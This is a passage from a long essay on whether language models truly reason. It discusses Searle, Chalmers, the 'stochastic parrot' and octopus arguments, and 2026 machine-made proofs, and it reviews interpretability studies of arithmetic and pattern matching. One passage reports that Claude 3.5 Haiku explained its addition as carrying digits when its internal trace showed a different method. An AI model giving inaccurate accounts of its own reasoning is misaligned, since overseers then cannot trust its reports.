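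Chalmers thinks that most properties, like giving light, depend on more than a system's causal topology. A plane on the ground can keep its causal topology, but it isn't flying. If someone gradually replaced the parts of a stomach with metal while keeping the causal pattern, it would eventually stop digesting food. A hurricane has to involve wind and air. He argues that beliefs, learning and perception are different, because a state counts as a belief by how it interacts with other states and with behaviour. If so, a computer that reproduced a brain's causal topology would have the brain's beliefs rather than just simulate them.

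Chalmers needs a further argument for conscious experience, a thought experiment in which someone replaces a brain's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job. Seth rejects it because he thinks no chip could do exactly the same job as a neuron. This dispute can stay open here if reasoning consists in some thoughts leading to others in the right way, as it does for Kornblith and for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, because reasoning then belongs with belief and learning.

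Chalmers also replies to the Chinese room argument. He says that a program is a list of symbols, but a computer running it is a physical system in which voltages change one another, much as neurons do. The man in the room makes the changes happen, but his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that the whole system is ignorant of it. Searle had tried to block this reply by having the man memorize all the rules, so that nothing in the system lies outside him. Chalmers answers that there would then be two systems in one head, and that we shouldn't expect the man to share the other system's mental states any more than he would share the experiences of an ant that crawled into his skull.

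Chalmers relies on other philosophers' work for the claim that a belief is nothing more than its causal role, which Searle would deny. But Chalmers at least says what kind of property reasoning would have to be to survive a change of material. He also allows that knowledge depends partly on surroundings, which is as true of brains as of computers. Someone who knows that it is raining stops knowing it if you move them somewhere dry, even if nothing in their brain changes.

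Hofstadter (1981), in *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, reaches a similar conclusion through a dialogue between three students. Chris objects that a simulated hurricane doesn't flood the machine room. Sandy replies that a detailed enough simulation could include people who get soaked, but later admits that it is "pretty silly" to call the simulation a hurricane. She thinks thought is different because it takes place in billions of physically different brains, so what counts must be the abstract pattern and not the medium. This argument is weak as it stands, because billions of physically different stomachs digest food and digestion still depends on chemistry.

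Sandy makes a better argument with a passage she adapts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If someone says that a cash register can't really calculate and can only spin its gears, one could equally say that it can't really spin its gears and can only follow the laws of physics. By the same reasoning, people can't calculate either, because they only fire neurons. A critic who says that a computer only pushes symbols around therefore has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to us. Searle answers that neurons have the right causal powers, but he doesn't say what those are.

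Reasoning therefore looks more like addition than rain, at least if it is defined by how one thought leads to another. That removes one reason to think that no computer could reason. It doesn't show that language models do reason, because Chalmers's argument covers systems that share the causal topology of a brain, and no one designed language models to share it. Whether their own organisation amounts to reasoning is a question about mechanism.

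### Simulated reasoning as reasoning

Kempt and Lavie count a model's simulated reasoning as real reasoning. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they say it can be "purely behavioral". They point out that children learn much of their reasoning by imitating others, and that adults often use methods whose principles they have never fully understood. They consider simulated reasoning a subset of human reasoning.

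They admit that this reasoning is brittle, but that doesn't support Searle's argument. Brittle reasoning can still be reasoning, just as an abacus with a sticky bead still adds even though it gets some sums wrong.

Kempt and Lavie also make a more serious concession, that the models lack grounding. If reasoning requires contact with the world, then language models can't reason. But they reject that requirement. They think some reasoning is a kind of behaviour for which understanding and intentionality are useful but not necessary. A critic who wants to use their concession still has to show that reasoning requires grounding.

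Kempt and Lavie's definition causes them more trouble than their concession does. If reasoning is purely behavioural, Block's machine, which only looks up stored replies, reasons too. They could exclude it by stressing the words "one's own intellectual capacity", since the cleverness in the replies is the programmers'. But then behaviour isn't enough, and we have to know how a system arrives at its answers. They come close to admitting this when they say we could classify what the models do as reasoning "without any further information about the system". More information about a model's inner workings might change that classification, but nothing in their definition makes its physical material relevant.

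### Why test scores don't bear on the claim

Searle's thought experiment assumes that the answers coming out of the room are as good as a native speaker's, and he argues that there is still no understanding. His claim therefore doesn't become less plausible when a model's benchmark score rises, or more plausible when it falls. He says that the computer's understanding is "zero", not partial like his own understanding of German, and a low score can't show this because someone with poor German would also fail many tests while still understanding some of the language.

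Searle accepts that behaviour can be evidence of a mind. If a robot acted just like a person, he says, we would be right to credit it with a mind as long as we knew nothing else about it. We would stop doing so if we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did. Since we already know that language models run on computers, he would see no reason to credit them with minds because of how they behave.

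The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro uses the term "mimicry trap" for this sort of pattern, in which people grant that a performance is impressive but then redescribe it as imitation, so that it no longer counts as evidence of intelligence. He finds the same pattern in the eighteenth-century reception of the poet Phillis Wheatley and in research on animals. Searle gives an argument for discounting performance, unlike someone who merely repeats the comparison with rain. But because he discounts performance, his claim depends entirely on that argument.

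Searle said that whether a different chemistry could produce understanding is an empirical question. But nobody can test this until someone specifies what the chemistry has to produce besides the right answers.

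## What "stochastic parrot" says, phrase by phrase

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from one sentence in a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues. The sentence describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using "probabilistic information about how they combine" but "without any reference to meaning".

The part about stitching is a claim about mechanism, so studies of models can provide evidence for or against it. The part about probabilities only describes how models work, and hardly anyone disputes it. The part about meaning concerns what a system can learn from text alone and is much closer to Searle's position.

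The sentence doesn't mention reasoning. To get from it to the claim that language models only mimic reasoning, a critic has to add either that this kind of stitching isn't reasoning or that nothing can reason without reference to meaning.

### The purpose of the paper

The paper, subtitled "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", is about the risks of building ever larger language models. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that training one large transformer, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. They also warn that collections of web text have grown too large for anyone to document, and that models trained on this text repeat its prejudices.

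The parrot sentence helps explain another risk. Readers automatically look for the intention behind a text, so fluent output seems to come from someone who means it and can answer for it. In the paper's example, a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, a program translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. Bender and colleagues feared that such mistakes would be harder to notice in more fluent translations.

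None of these warnings depends on models being unable to reason, since a model that proves theorems still uses electricity and can still repeat a prejudice.

### Stitching and probabilities

GPT-3 worked with probabilities, and so do the models that proved theorems in 2026, so we can't use the phrase about probabilities to determine which of them reason, if any do. Concluding that a model doesn't reason because it works by statistics requires a further argument.

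"Haphazardly stitching together" is a stronger claim, but how much stronger is unclear. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, an essay that separates seven claims people make with "stochastic parrot", takes it to describe a Markov chain, a system that picks the next word from fixed odds of one word following another. Older models based on word counts worked like that. A commenter on the essay objects that Bender and colleagues knew the difference between those models and transformers. Their paper supports this objection, explaining that the older models usually looked back over five words or fewer, while transformers take in far more and produce text that seems coherent for paragraphs.

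For the phrase to be a real claim about mechanism, it has to mean that the model puts pieces together because similar pieces have gone together before, not because of what they contribute to an argument. A weaker interpretation is that a model trained only in prediction does nothing but predict the next token from what came before. This is true, but it leaves the word "haphazardly" unexplained.

There was good evidence for this at the time, at least about BERT. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes two studies. In one, Niven and Kao examined a test on which BERT did surprisingly well, where a model has to pick the assumption that makes an argument work. When they added negated versions of the items, so that telltale words no longer favoured either answer, BERT's score fell to chance.

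In the other study, McCoy and colleagues tested whether BERT could tell when one sentence follows from another, and found that it relied on overlapping words. A system that does this would accept "the judge smiled" as following from "the lawyer near the judge smiled". On sentences designed so that word overlap gives the wrong answer, BERT scored well below chance. That is stronger evidence that it followed a wrong rule than a score at chance would be, because guessing alone would get about half the answers right.

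### The octopus and the cable

The phrase about meaning rests on an argument Bender and Alexander Koller had published eight months earlier. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a response to that argument, traces the dispute to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018.

Bender and Koller call anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds, a form. Meaning is the relation between a form and a communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across or bring about. They write it as

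M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which expression e can evoke intent i. To understand an expression is to work out the intent. If someone says "It's cold in here", for example, the intent may be to get you to close the window. The words themselves only mention the temperature, and you work out the rest from the situation.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. O, an extremely intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is very good at spotting patterns, and in time he can predict how B will reply to almost anything. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A himself.

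O handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, O doesn't know what a coconut is. But B used to say "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about similar-sounding things, so O says that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon with them. Bender and Koller think O would now fail, because he can't connect the words to bears or sticks.

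The argument has three premises:

1. The training data of a language model contains only form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to recover that relation.

It follows that a language model can't learn meaning.

The opening premise is true by definition, because Bender and Koller use "language model" only for systems trained solely to predict text. Many current models have had other training, and some of it provides what the octopus lacked. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a computer program as the function that maps its inputs to its outputs. In DeepSeek's reward training, for instance, the reward for code depended on what the code produced when it ran. By their definition, that training carried information about what programs mean, though not about what words like "coconut" mean.

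One could also question the premise about what meaning is. If a word's meaning lies partly in its relations to other words, as "bachelor" is related to "unmarried", then a system could learn part of that meaning from text. Bender and Koller allow that an intent may concern an abstract world, such as a computer's file system, so the thing outside language need not be physical.

The main reply is to the claim that form doesn't contain enough information. People write about the world, so the patterns in their writing depend partly on what the world is like. After enough messages about coconuts, O could work out that they grow on trees, are hard and heavy, and hurt when they land on someone. He still couldn't pick one out from a row of objects, but A only wants advice, and O may be able to give good advice if he knows how sticks, bears and sharp points are related.

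Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on all the correct Java code on GitHub, but without any sample inputs or outputs. Real training text includes such samples, because code often comes with tests that state what a function should return for a given input.

Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a line-by-line reading of the parrot passage, considers a similar objection. Bender and colleagues wrote that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", but Salvaggio points out that much of the web consists of people doing that. He replies on their behalf that the text preserves only the surface of the exchange, not the intent behind it. A dog can go to church, he writes, but it can't be Catholic. His reply works if understanding an intent requires taking part in the practice of sharing thoughts, but the text may be enough if understanding requires only working out what the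 writer wanted.

### How far this is a substrate claim

Bender and Koller discuss Searle's Chinese room but don't share his assumption that the answers would be perfect. They predicted that a system trained only on form would "fail a sufficiently sensitive test". When they asked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for help against a bear, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" According to another reader of *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, they also thought that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Chatbots now handle both easily.

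This could mean that the models have learned some meaning, or that training on more than text has helped them. But the parrot paper, published eight months after *Climbing towards NLU*, offers a third option. It asks whether we learn anything from a model that can "cheat its way through tests" of understanding, and says that the coherence of a model's text is in the eye of the beholder. If readers supply all the meaning, a better answer only gives them more to interpret, so it doesn't count against the claim.

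The phrase about meaning is a substrate claim in one respect, because it implies that the system lacks physical contact with the world and that no performance can make up for this. But the claim doesn't depend on what the system is made of. Searle thought that adding cameras and moving parts would change nothing, whereas on Bender and Koller's account a silicon system could have meaning if it learned words while handling the things they refer to. Developers could therefore make the claim false of new models by training them differently, though a high score alone could not make it false.

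Some language models work inside larger programs that control the style or topic of their output. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues explain why such control doesn't amount to communicative intent. One way to tell the two apart, they write, is to ask whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. That is a sensible question to ask about a chatbot, but the answer can't settle whether the model reasons, because a company could accept legal responsibility for everything its chatbot writes without changing the model.

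### Clarifications from 2026

Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", both discussed the phrase again in 2026, Bender in a post of "Frequently Unasked Questions". In passages quoted in the discussion of *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, Mitchell says that models use what they have learned about how text fits together to "parrot smaller spans of text" that are likely to come next, and that they aren't designed to repeat text word for word. She also distinguishes language models from the AI systems that developers build with them, which she says are not stochastic parrots.

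Salvaggio makes a similar adjustment in *on flocks*, where he calls systems of several agents working together "stochastic flocks" instead of parrots.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the vocabulary of the whole debate, arguing that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People use it for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, recommend products or generate text, and she thinks that grouping them together is part of the sales pitch. If she is right, whether "AI" can reason depends on which technology is meant, but it still makes sense to ask whether a particular language model can.

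Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend describing systems by what people build them to do or use them for, and avoiding "aggrandizing metaphors about cognition". Someone who follows this advice won't write that a model reasoned its way to a proof, but the advice is about wording and doesn't settle what the model did. Bender still uses the idea of imitation. Her list of her work, *Media*, includes a March 2026 article with Alex Hanna whose Italian title means "Statistical imitation: why ChatGPT seems intelligent without really being so".

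### Stitching and the proofs of 2026

On 20 November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a blog post titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. He meant "stochastic parrots" ironically, but many people on social media complained that he was belittling the models, so he added a note in which he laughed at the misunderstanding.

Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Bernhard Riemann put forward the original hypothesis in 1859, and it is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number x above 1 had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, you would expect about 78,630 primes up to a million, and there are actually 78,498. The hypothesis implies that this gap never grows much faster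 than the square root of the number you count up to, which for a million is 1,000. In the same month, models also proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

Whether these proofs refute the stitching claim depends on what counts as stitching. Every Lean proof consists of symbols and rules that its author, human or model, already knew. If any new arrangement of familiar pieces is stitching, no proof could refute the claim, and it would apply to mathematicians too. Almost any new theorem would refute the claim if stitching meant copying long passages, but Mitchell has said that parroting doesn't mean this.

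The claim is worth testing only if recombination rules out choosing a step because it advances the proof. A system that only stitches text together would write a step because similar steps followed similar text in its training data. It wouldn't keep track of what it had already proved or what it still had to prove.

A proof checker can make up for some of this, because it rejects invalid steps and lets the system try again. But many valid steps don't help. Proving that 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3, for example, gets you no closer to the Riemann hypothesis. If there were only 10 valid steps at each stage and only one of them helped, a blind search for a 100-step proof would have 10<sup>100</sup> paths to try. Patterns from older proofs would help with routine stretches, but for the rest, something in the system has to recognise which steps are promising in a situation that no earlier text covers.

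A critic could answer that the models combined known techniques, and they may well have. Aaronson mentions that AI had already proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, and the later proof may have built on it. But a technique is not a sequence of words, and applying it to a new problem requires seeing where it fits. Mathematicians get many of their results this way. If recombination means only this, it is a way of reasoning.

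Two other things could weaken the evidence. Alpöge directed the work, so any ideas he supplied are his and not the models'. Noah Snyder also suggested, in a comment on Aaronson's post, that a human may have proved the hypothesis some months earlier in about 2% of the pages. If such a proof had been public, the models might have seen it. They would still have had to turn it into a proof many times longer that Lean would accept, but doing that is less impressive than finding a proof.

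Unless one of these turns out to explain most of the result, the stitching phrase is false of the systems that produced the proof. It could still be true of BERT, and the studies that Bender and Koller cite suggest that it was, at least on those tasks. Bender and colleagues can also say that they were describing systems trained only to predict text. The proof would then not count against their sentence, but the sentence would no longer apply to the models people now argue about.

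The proofs don't affect the phrase about meaning. Lean checks symbols by their form alone, much as Searle's man matched Chinese characters by their shapes. Bender and colleagues always allowed that models could succeed at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", and writing a formal proof is such a task, so a valid proof doesn't show that the model can connect words to the things they refer to.

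But the proofs make that phrase harder to use as a mimicry charge. A critic who relies on it now has to say either that proving the Riemann hypothesis took no reasoning or that a system can reason without reference to meaning. The second option gives up the charge. Someone like Boghossian, who thinks a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion, could choose the first, but the charge would then rest on his condition and wouldn't need the octopus thought experiment. Bender and Koller themselves treat connecting words to things and reasoning as separate abilities, since they say the bear problem calls for the former "as well as reasoning and creative thinking".

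### Proofs that nobody has read

Some complaints about AI-made mathematics sound like the mimicry charge but make a different objection. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They sum up their objection as "correctness is not comprehension" and deny that the release was a leap in machine reasoning.

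Their view goes back to a 1979 paper they wrote with Alan Perlis, which argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. People read the proof, look for mistakes, simplify it, teach it and use its ideas elsewhere. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) interprets this as a claim that proofs become trustworthy through their readers, so a proof that nobody can read can't be trusted. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) agrees that acceptance is social but argues that the three were wrong about where the process would end up.

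Part of DeMillo and Lipton's case does concern whether the proofs are correct. A computer can check a proof perfectly without detecting that the definitions are wrong. Leonhard Euler claimed that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a solid shaped like a picture frame, the answer is 0. Euler hadn't thought to exclude such shapes, and mathematicians took about a century to settle on a definition that did. A model that proved a theorem about the wrong definition wouldn't have solved the problem. DeMillo and Lipton also point to bugs in Lean that let false proofs through. Aaronson wants such bugs fixed urgently, but notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed retracting, while several without one had.

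Their main objection would apply even if every proof were correct. They argue that a proof is useful because other people can learn its techniques and apply them to new problems. If nobody can follow it, knowing that it exists is like knowing that a computer has calculated the trillionth digit of π.

This objection is about whether readers can follow the proof. DeMillo and Lipton could make the same complaint about a hermit who spent her life writing millions of lines of correct Lean that nobody else could follow, but it would be odd to say that she had only imitated reasoning. If a model wrote a two-page proof that students could learn from, DeMillo and Lipton would have much less to complain about, but someone who thinks models are parrots might not change their mind. Aaronson, who dismisses the parrot charge, also says that mathematicians won't be satisfied with the 17 million lines until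 they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he expects to take years.

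## "Pattern matching" as a claim about what happens inside the model

Critics who say that models match patterns are usually making a claim about mechanism, but the phrase covers several mechanisms, some much shallower than others. To add 36 and 59, a model could recall a stored line, "36 + 59 = 95". It could put the new numbers into a learned template, such as "Ann has _ apples and buys _ more", that comes with a worked solution. It could combine heuristics that don't give the answer alone, where one might narrow the sum to somewhere around 90 and another might show that it ends in 5. Or it could run a general method that works for numbers of any length, such as the column addition that children learn.

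Recall fails on every sum the model hasn't stored. A template fails on a different kind of problem that happens to match its wording, and heuristics fail when they are too imprecise to single out one answer. A general method works in all these cases, although a system may still make mistakes carrying it out. Critics mostly agree that models don't run general methods, but they disagree about what happens instead. Evidence against recall may not count against templates or heuristics.

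### Approximate retrieval

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) argues that language models do "universal approximate retrieval". On his account, a model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, mixing pieces of its training text, whereas a database returns exactly what was stored in it. He compares language models to n-gram models, older systems based on word counts, and calls GPT-3.5 roughly a 3,001-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous 3,000.

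That makes the claim sound more definite than it is. Hardly any passage of 3,000 words occurs twice, so the model would have to retrieve texts that merely resemble the one in front of it, and the claim's meaning depends on what counts as resemblance. If it means sharing words and phrases, Kambhampati is describing a shallow process. But if two problems resemble each other whenever the same method solves both, then finding a problem that resembles the current one is a large part of what a good mathematician does.

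Kambhampati's main evidence comes from planning problems such as Blocks World, a toy task of stacking blocks in a required order. GPT-4 produced correct plans about 30% of the time. When his group disguised the names of the objects and actions but kept the logic, GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply, while ordinary planning programs still solved the problems easily. GPT-4 evidently depended on the familiar names, though the test doesn't show how it used them.

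Kambhampati would not accept better scores alone as evidence of reasoning. He thinks that training a model on more planning problems only turns planning into retrieval, and that a shortcut to an answer counts as reasoning only if the system can establish from first principles that the answer is correct. He sees the same difficulty in telling reasoning from retrieval in people. The interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" may once have tested analytical skill, but now it mostly identifies candidates who have studied lists of interview questions.

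### Fragments of worked solutions

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made a more detailed proposal, based on representing each problem as a graph of small steps. To multiply 7 by 49, for example, you work out 7 × 9 = 63, write down 3 and carry 6, then work out 7 × 4 = 28 and add the 6 to get 34, which gives 343. The steps for 7 × 9 also occur in 7 × 19 and 7 × 29. Dziri and colleagues suggested that models succeed by matching fragments like these to ones they have seen, and fail when they have to combine steps in unfamiliar ways.

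"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) reports on training GPT-3 with about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The model became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when it was trained on fully written-out steps. Parts of the calculations for problems it got right had also appeared in training much more often than parts of the calculations for problems it got wrong.

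The failure on larger problems is the stronger evidence, because column multiplication works the same way at any size. The link with frequency is weaker evidence, because a child who has practised 7 × 9 more than 7 × 8 will make fewer mistakes with it even though she is multiplying in both cases. Dziri and colleagues couldn't see the models' internal activity, so they could establish only correlations.

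Dziri and colleagues tested the model on multiplying four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size they had left out of the training. Of the model's correct final answers, 82.3% followed working that contained at least one error, so those answers can't have come simply from carrying out the written steps. The researchers suspect that the model had memorized some products.

Another argument is mathematical and concerns long problems. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of getting n steps right is (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. With an error rate of 1%, the chance is about 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100. But a system that used the right method and made occasional errors would show the same decline, so the decline is not evidence of pattern matching.

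Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, defend an explanation of this kind for newer models. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 about 200,000 prompts across eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list. They assume that a model's attention is slightly imprecise and that these small errors build up over a long task until the model outputs a wrong token. A formula with two adjustable numbers, the amount of noise and the number of ways to go wrong, fitted most of the results well. A good fit doesn't prove that noise is the cause, and they also found some signs that models use inconsistent methods for arithmetic. Still, because noise could also explain failures on long problems, those failures alone don't show that a model is matching fragments.

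### Accuracy that follows frequency

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) based a prediction on how models learn. They expected a system trained on internet text to do better when a task or its answer is common in that text, even if frequency doesn't affect which answer is correct.

One task was to decode a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places back in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." For the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The first four words of that answer have the right number of letters, but the rest is just plausible English.

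GPT-4 also did better when the answer was a likely sequence of words. It decoded 51% of messages with likely answers but 13% of those with unlikely ones. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

A general decoding method would work equally well on shifts of 12 and 13, so these results are evidence against GPT-4 using one. GPT-4 had presumably never seen most of the coded sentences but still decoded many of them, so the results don't suggest pure recall either. More likely, it worked out some of the letters and filled in the rest with what usually comes next, much as people read bad handwriting.

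A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), found that o1, which OpenAI trained to reason, was much less sensitive than earlier models to how common a task is. Some difference between common and rare tasks remained on harder versions of the tasks and in the number of tokens o1 used.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked inside four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, as the models completed arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They found that the models used something between memorized answers and a general method.

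To find the parts of the model that mattered, they ran it on that sum but replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different sum, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made 158 less probable and 38 more probable, the part contributed to the answer. They narrowed the final stage of the calculation down to about 200 neurons (numbers computed by a feed-forward step) in each of 16 layers, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in those layers.

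Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range more probable. Others respond to whether a number is even, for example. None of them gives the answer alone, but their effects add up. Suppose one neuron makes answers from 150 to 180 more probable, another does the same for answers that end in 8, and a third for answers from 140 to 160. The only answer that all three make more probable is 158.

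The researchers could sort 91% of the neurons into types like these. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on sums that fitted that type's pattern, and by less on other sums. The remaining types still supported the right answer. When they instead switched off 25 neurons per layer, drawn from several of the types that applied to a particular sum, one model's accuracy fell close to zero.

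So these models weren't looking up stored sums or doing column arithmetic. Their mistakes fit this explanation too. The sums they got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average than the ones they got right, but those neurons gave less total support to the correct answer.

The way the models receive numbers may have largely prevented them from subtracting digit by digit, though. Llama 3 treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it receives 226 whole and not as the separate digits that column subtraction needs. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that receive single digits might work differently. They also chose the types of pattern themselves, so they could have missed one that makes no sense to people.

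### One addition, two paths

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small commercial models. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million "features" replace the neurons. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas or "ends in 6". The researchers traced how the features affected one another on a given prompt, then changed them in the real model to see whether its output changed as predicted.

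On paper, you add 36 and 59 from the right. You work out 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1, then work out 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, which gives 95. Claude 3.5 Haiku got there differently:

1. On an exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits. It works like one entry in a one-digit addition table and leads to a feature for sums that end in 5.
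2. On an approximate path, which runs at the same time, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
3. The two paths combine. Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

The trace shows no step that carries the 1. The model still gets the right answer if its estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, because the nearest number with the right last digit is then the true sum. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85 instead of 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing sums in a single step.

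Each path is a heuristic, but together they require storing far fewer cases than memorizing every sum would. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but only 100 pairs of final digits.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum. In one list of references, it was active where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes.

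A template for written sums wouldn't help the model do arithmetic in a list of references. The model seems to have a method for a piece of arithmetic that it can use in any problem that requires it, although the researchers couldn't yet explain how it recognises such problems.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues studied inferences about facts as well as arithmetic. They gave the model a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it produced "Austin". The model could have used a stored direct link between Dallas and Austin, or it could have combined the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

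The trace showed features for Texas between Dallas and Austin. To test whether the answer depended on them, the researchers suppressed these features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a stored link from Dallas to Austin, the change should have made no difference, because the sentence still mentioned Dallas. The trace also contained a direct link, so the model was using both the shortcut and the two-step inference.

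A medical example involved an intermediate step, a diagnosis that the prompt never named. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, and features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. Features for such disorders had also been active before the change.

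These examples are hand-picked successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the trace captured only a small part of what the model was doing. In another medical case, they couldn't tell whether the model was weighing two diagnoses against each other. The examples show that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes uses intermediate conclusions, but not that it usually does. The model is also older and smaller than the ones that proved theorems in 2026, and it answered these prompts without writing out any steps first.

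### Documents that teach a procedure

Another way to detect recall is to find which training documents an answer depends on. You could remove a document, retrain the model and see how much less probable the answer becomes, but nobody could do that for millions of documents. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) approximated this effect with an influence function. A document has an influence of 1 if including it would raise the natural logarithm of the answer's probability by 1, which multiplies the probability by about 2.7. To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each score by how much information the answer contained.

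Researchers scored 5 million training documents for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7.

If the models were recalling their answers, the most influential documents should contain those answers. For factual questions, the answer was among the top 500 documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though the answers did appear elsewhere in the documents. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found the result of an intermediate step outside the top 500.

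The influential documents tended to show how to solve that kind of problem. For questions about the slope of a line through two points, they included code and textbook problems with the formula (y<sub>2</sub> − y<sub>1</sub>)/(x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>). A document that influenced the model's response to one slope question usually had a similar influence on its responses to the others, even though the numbers were different. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on sequences generated by simple algorithms improves particular algorithmic skills, and that which skills improve depends on the algorithm. This supports the idea that models can learn from procedures.

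Ruis and colleagues examined only a sample of the training data, so they might have missed the documents that mattered most. They think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and they are probably right, since a model would hardly need a rare document to work out 7 − 4.

A bigger limitation is that the finding also fits a template, because a model that puts new numbers into a memorized slope formula would depend on exactly these documents. But the formula works for any two points with different x values, so for this task the template is the general method. Critics who call this pattern matching are right, but the model has also learned how to calculate slopes.

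### A definition that can fail

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) avoids this overlap by defining pattern matching precisely, as swapping pieces of input that have led to the same results in the same contexts. Suppose a learner has seen that the state containing Dallas and the state containing Houston both have Austin as their capital, and that the flower of the state containing Dallas is the bluebonnet. It can then swap Houston for Dallas and correctly name the flower of Houston's state without having seen that question.

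The "coverage" of the training data is the set of inputs that a learner can reach from it by such swaps. If the learner reliably gets inputs outside the coverage right, it must be using something besides pattern matching.

To study pattern matching alone, Chang and colleagues trained small models on artificial tasks with 50 symbols. One table, filled in at random, mapped two input symbols to a hidden intermediate symbol, and another mapped that symbol and a third input to the answer. The models' accuracy was at chance, 1 in 50, on inputs outside the coverage. For inputs within it, accuracy was higher when more examples supported the necessary swaps.

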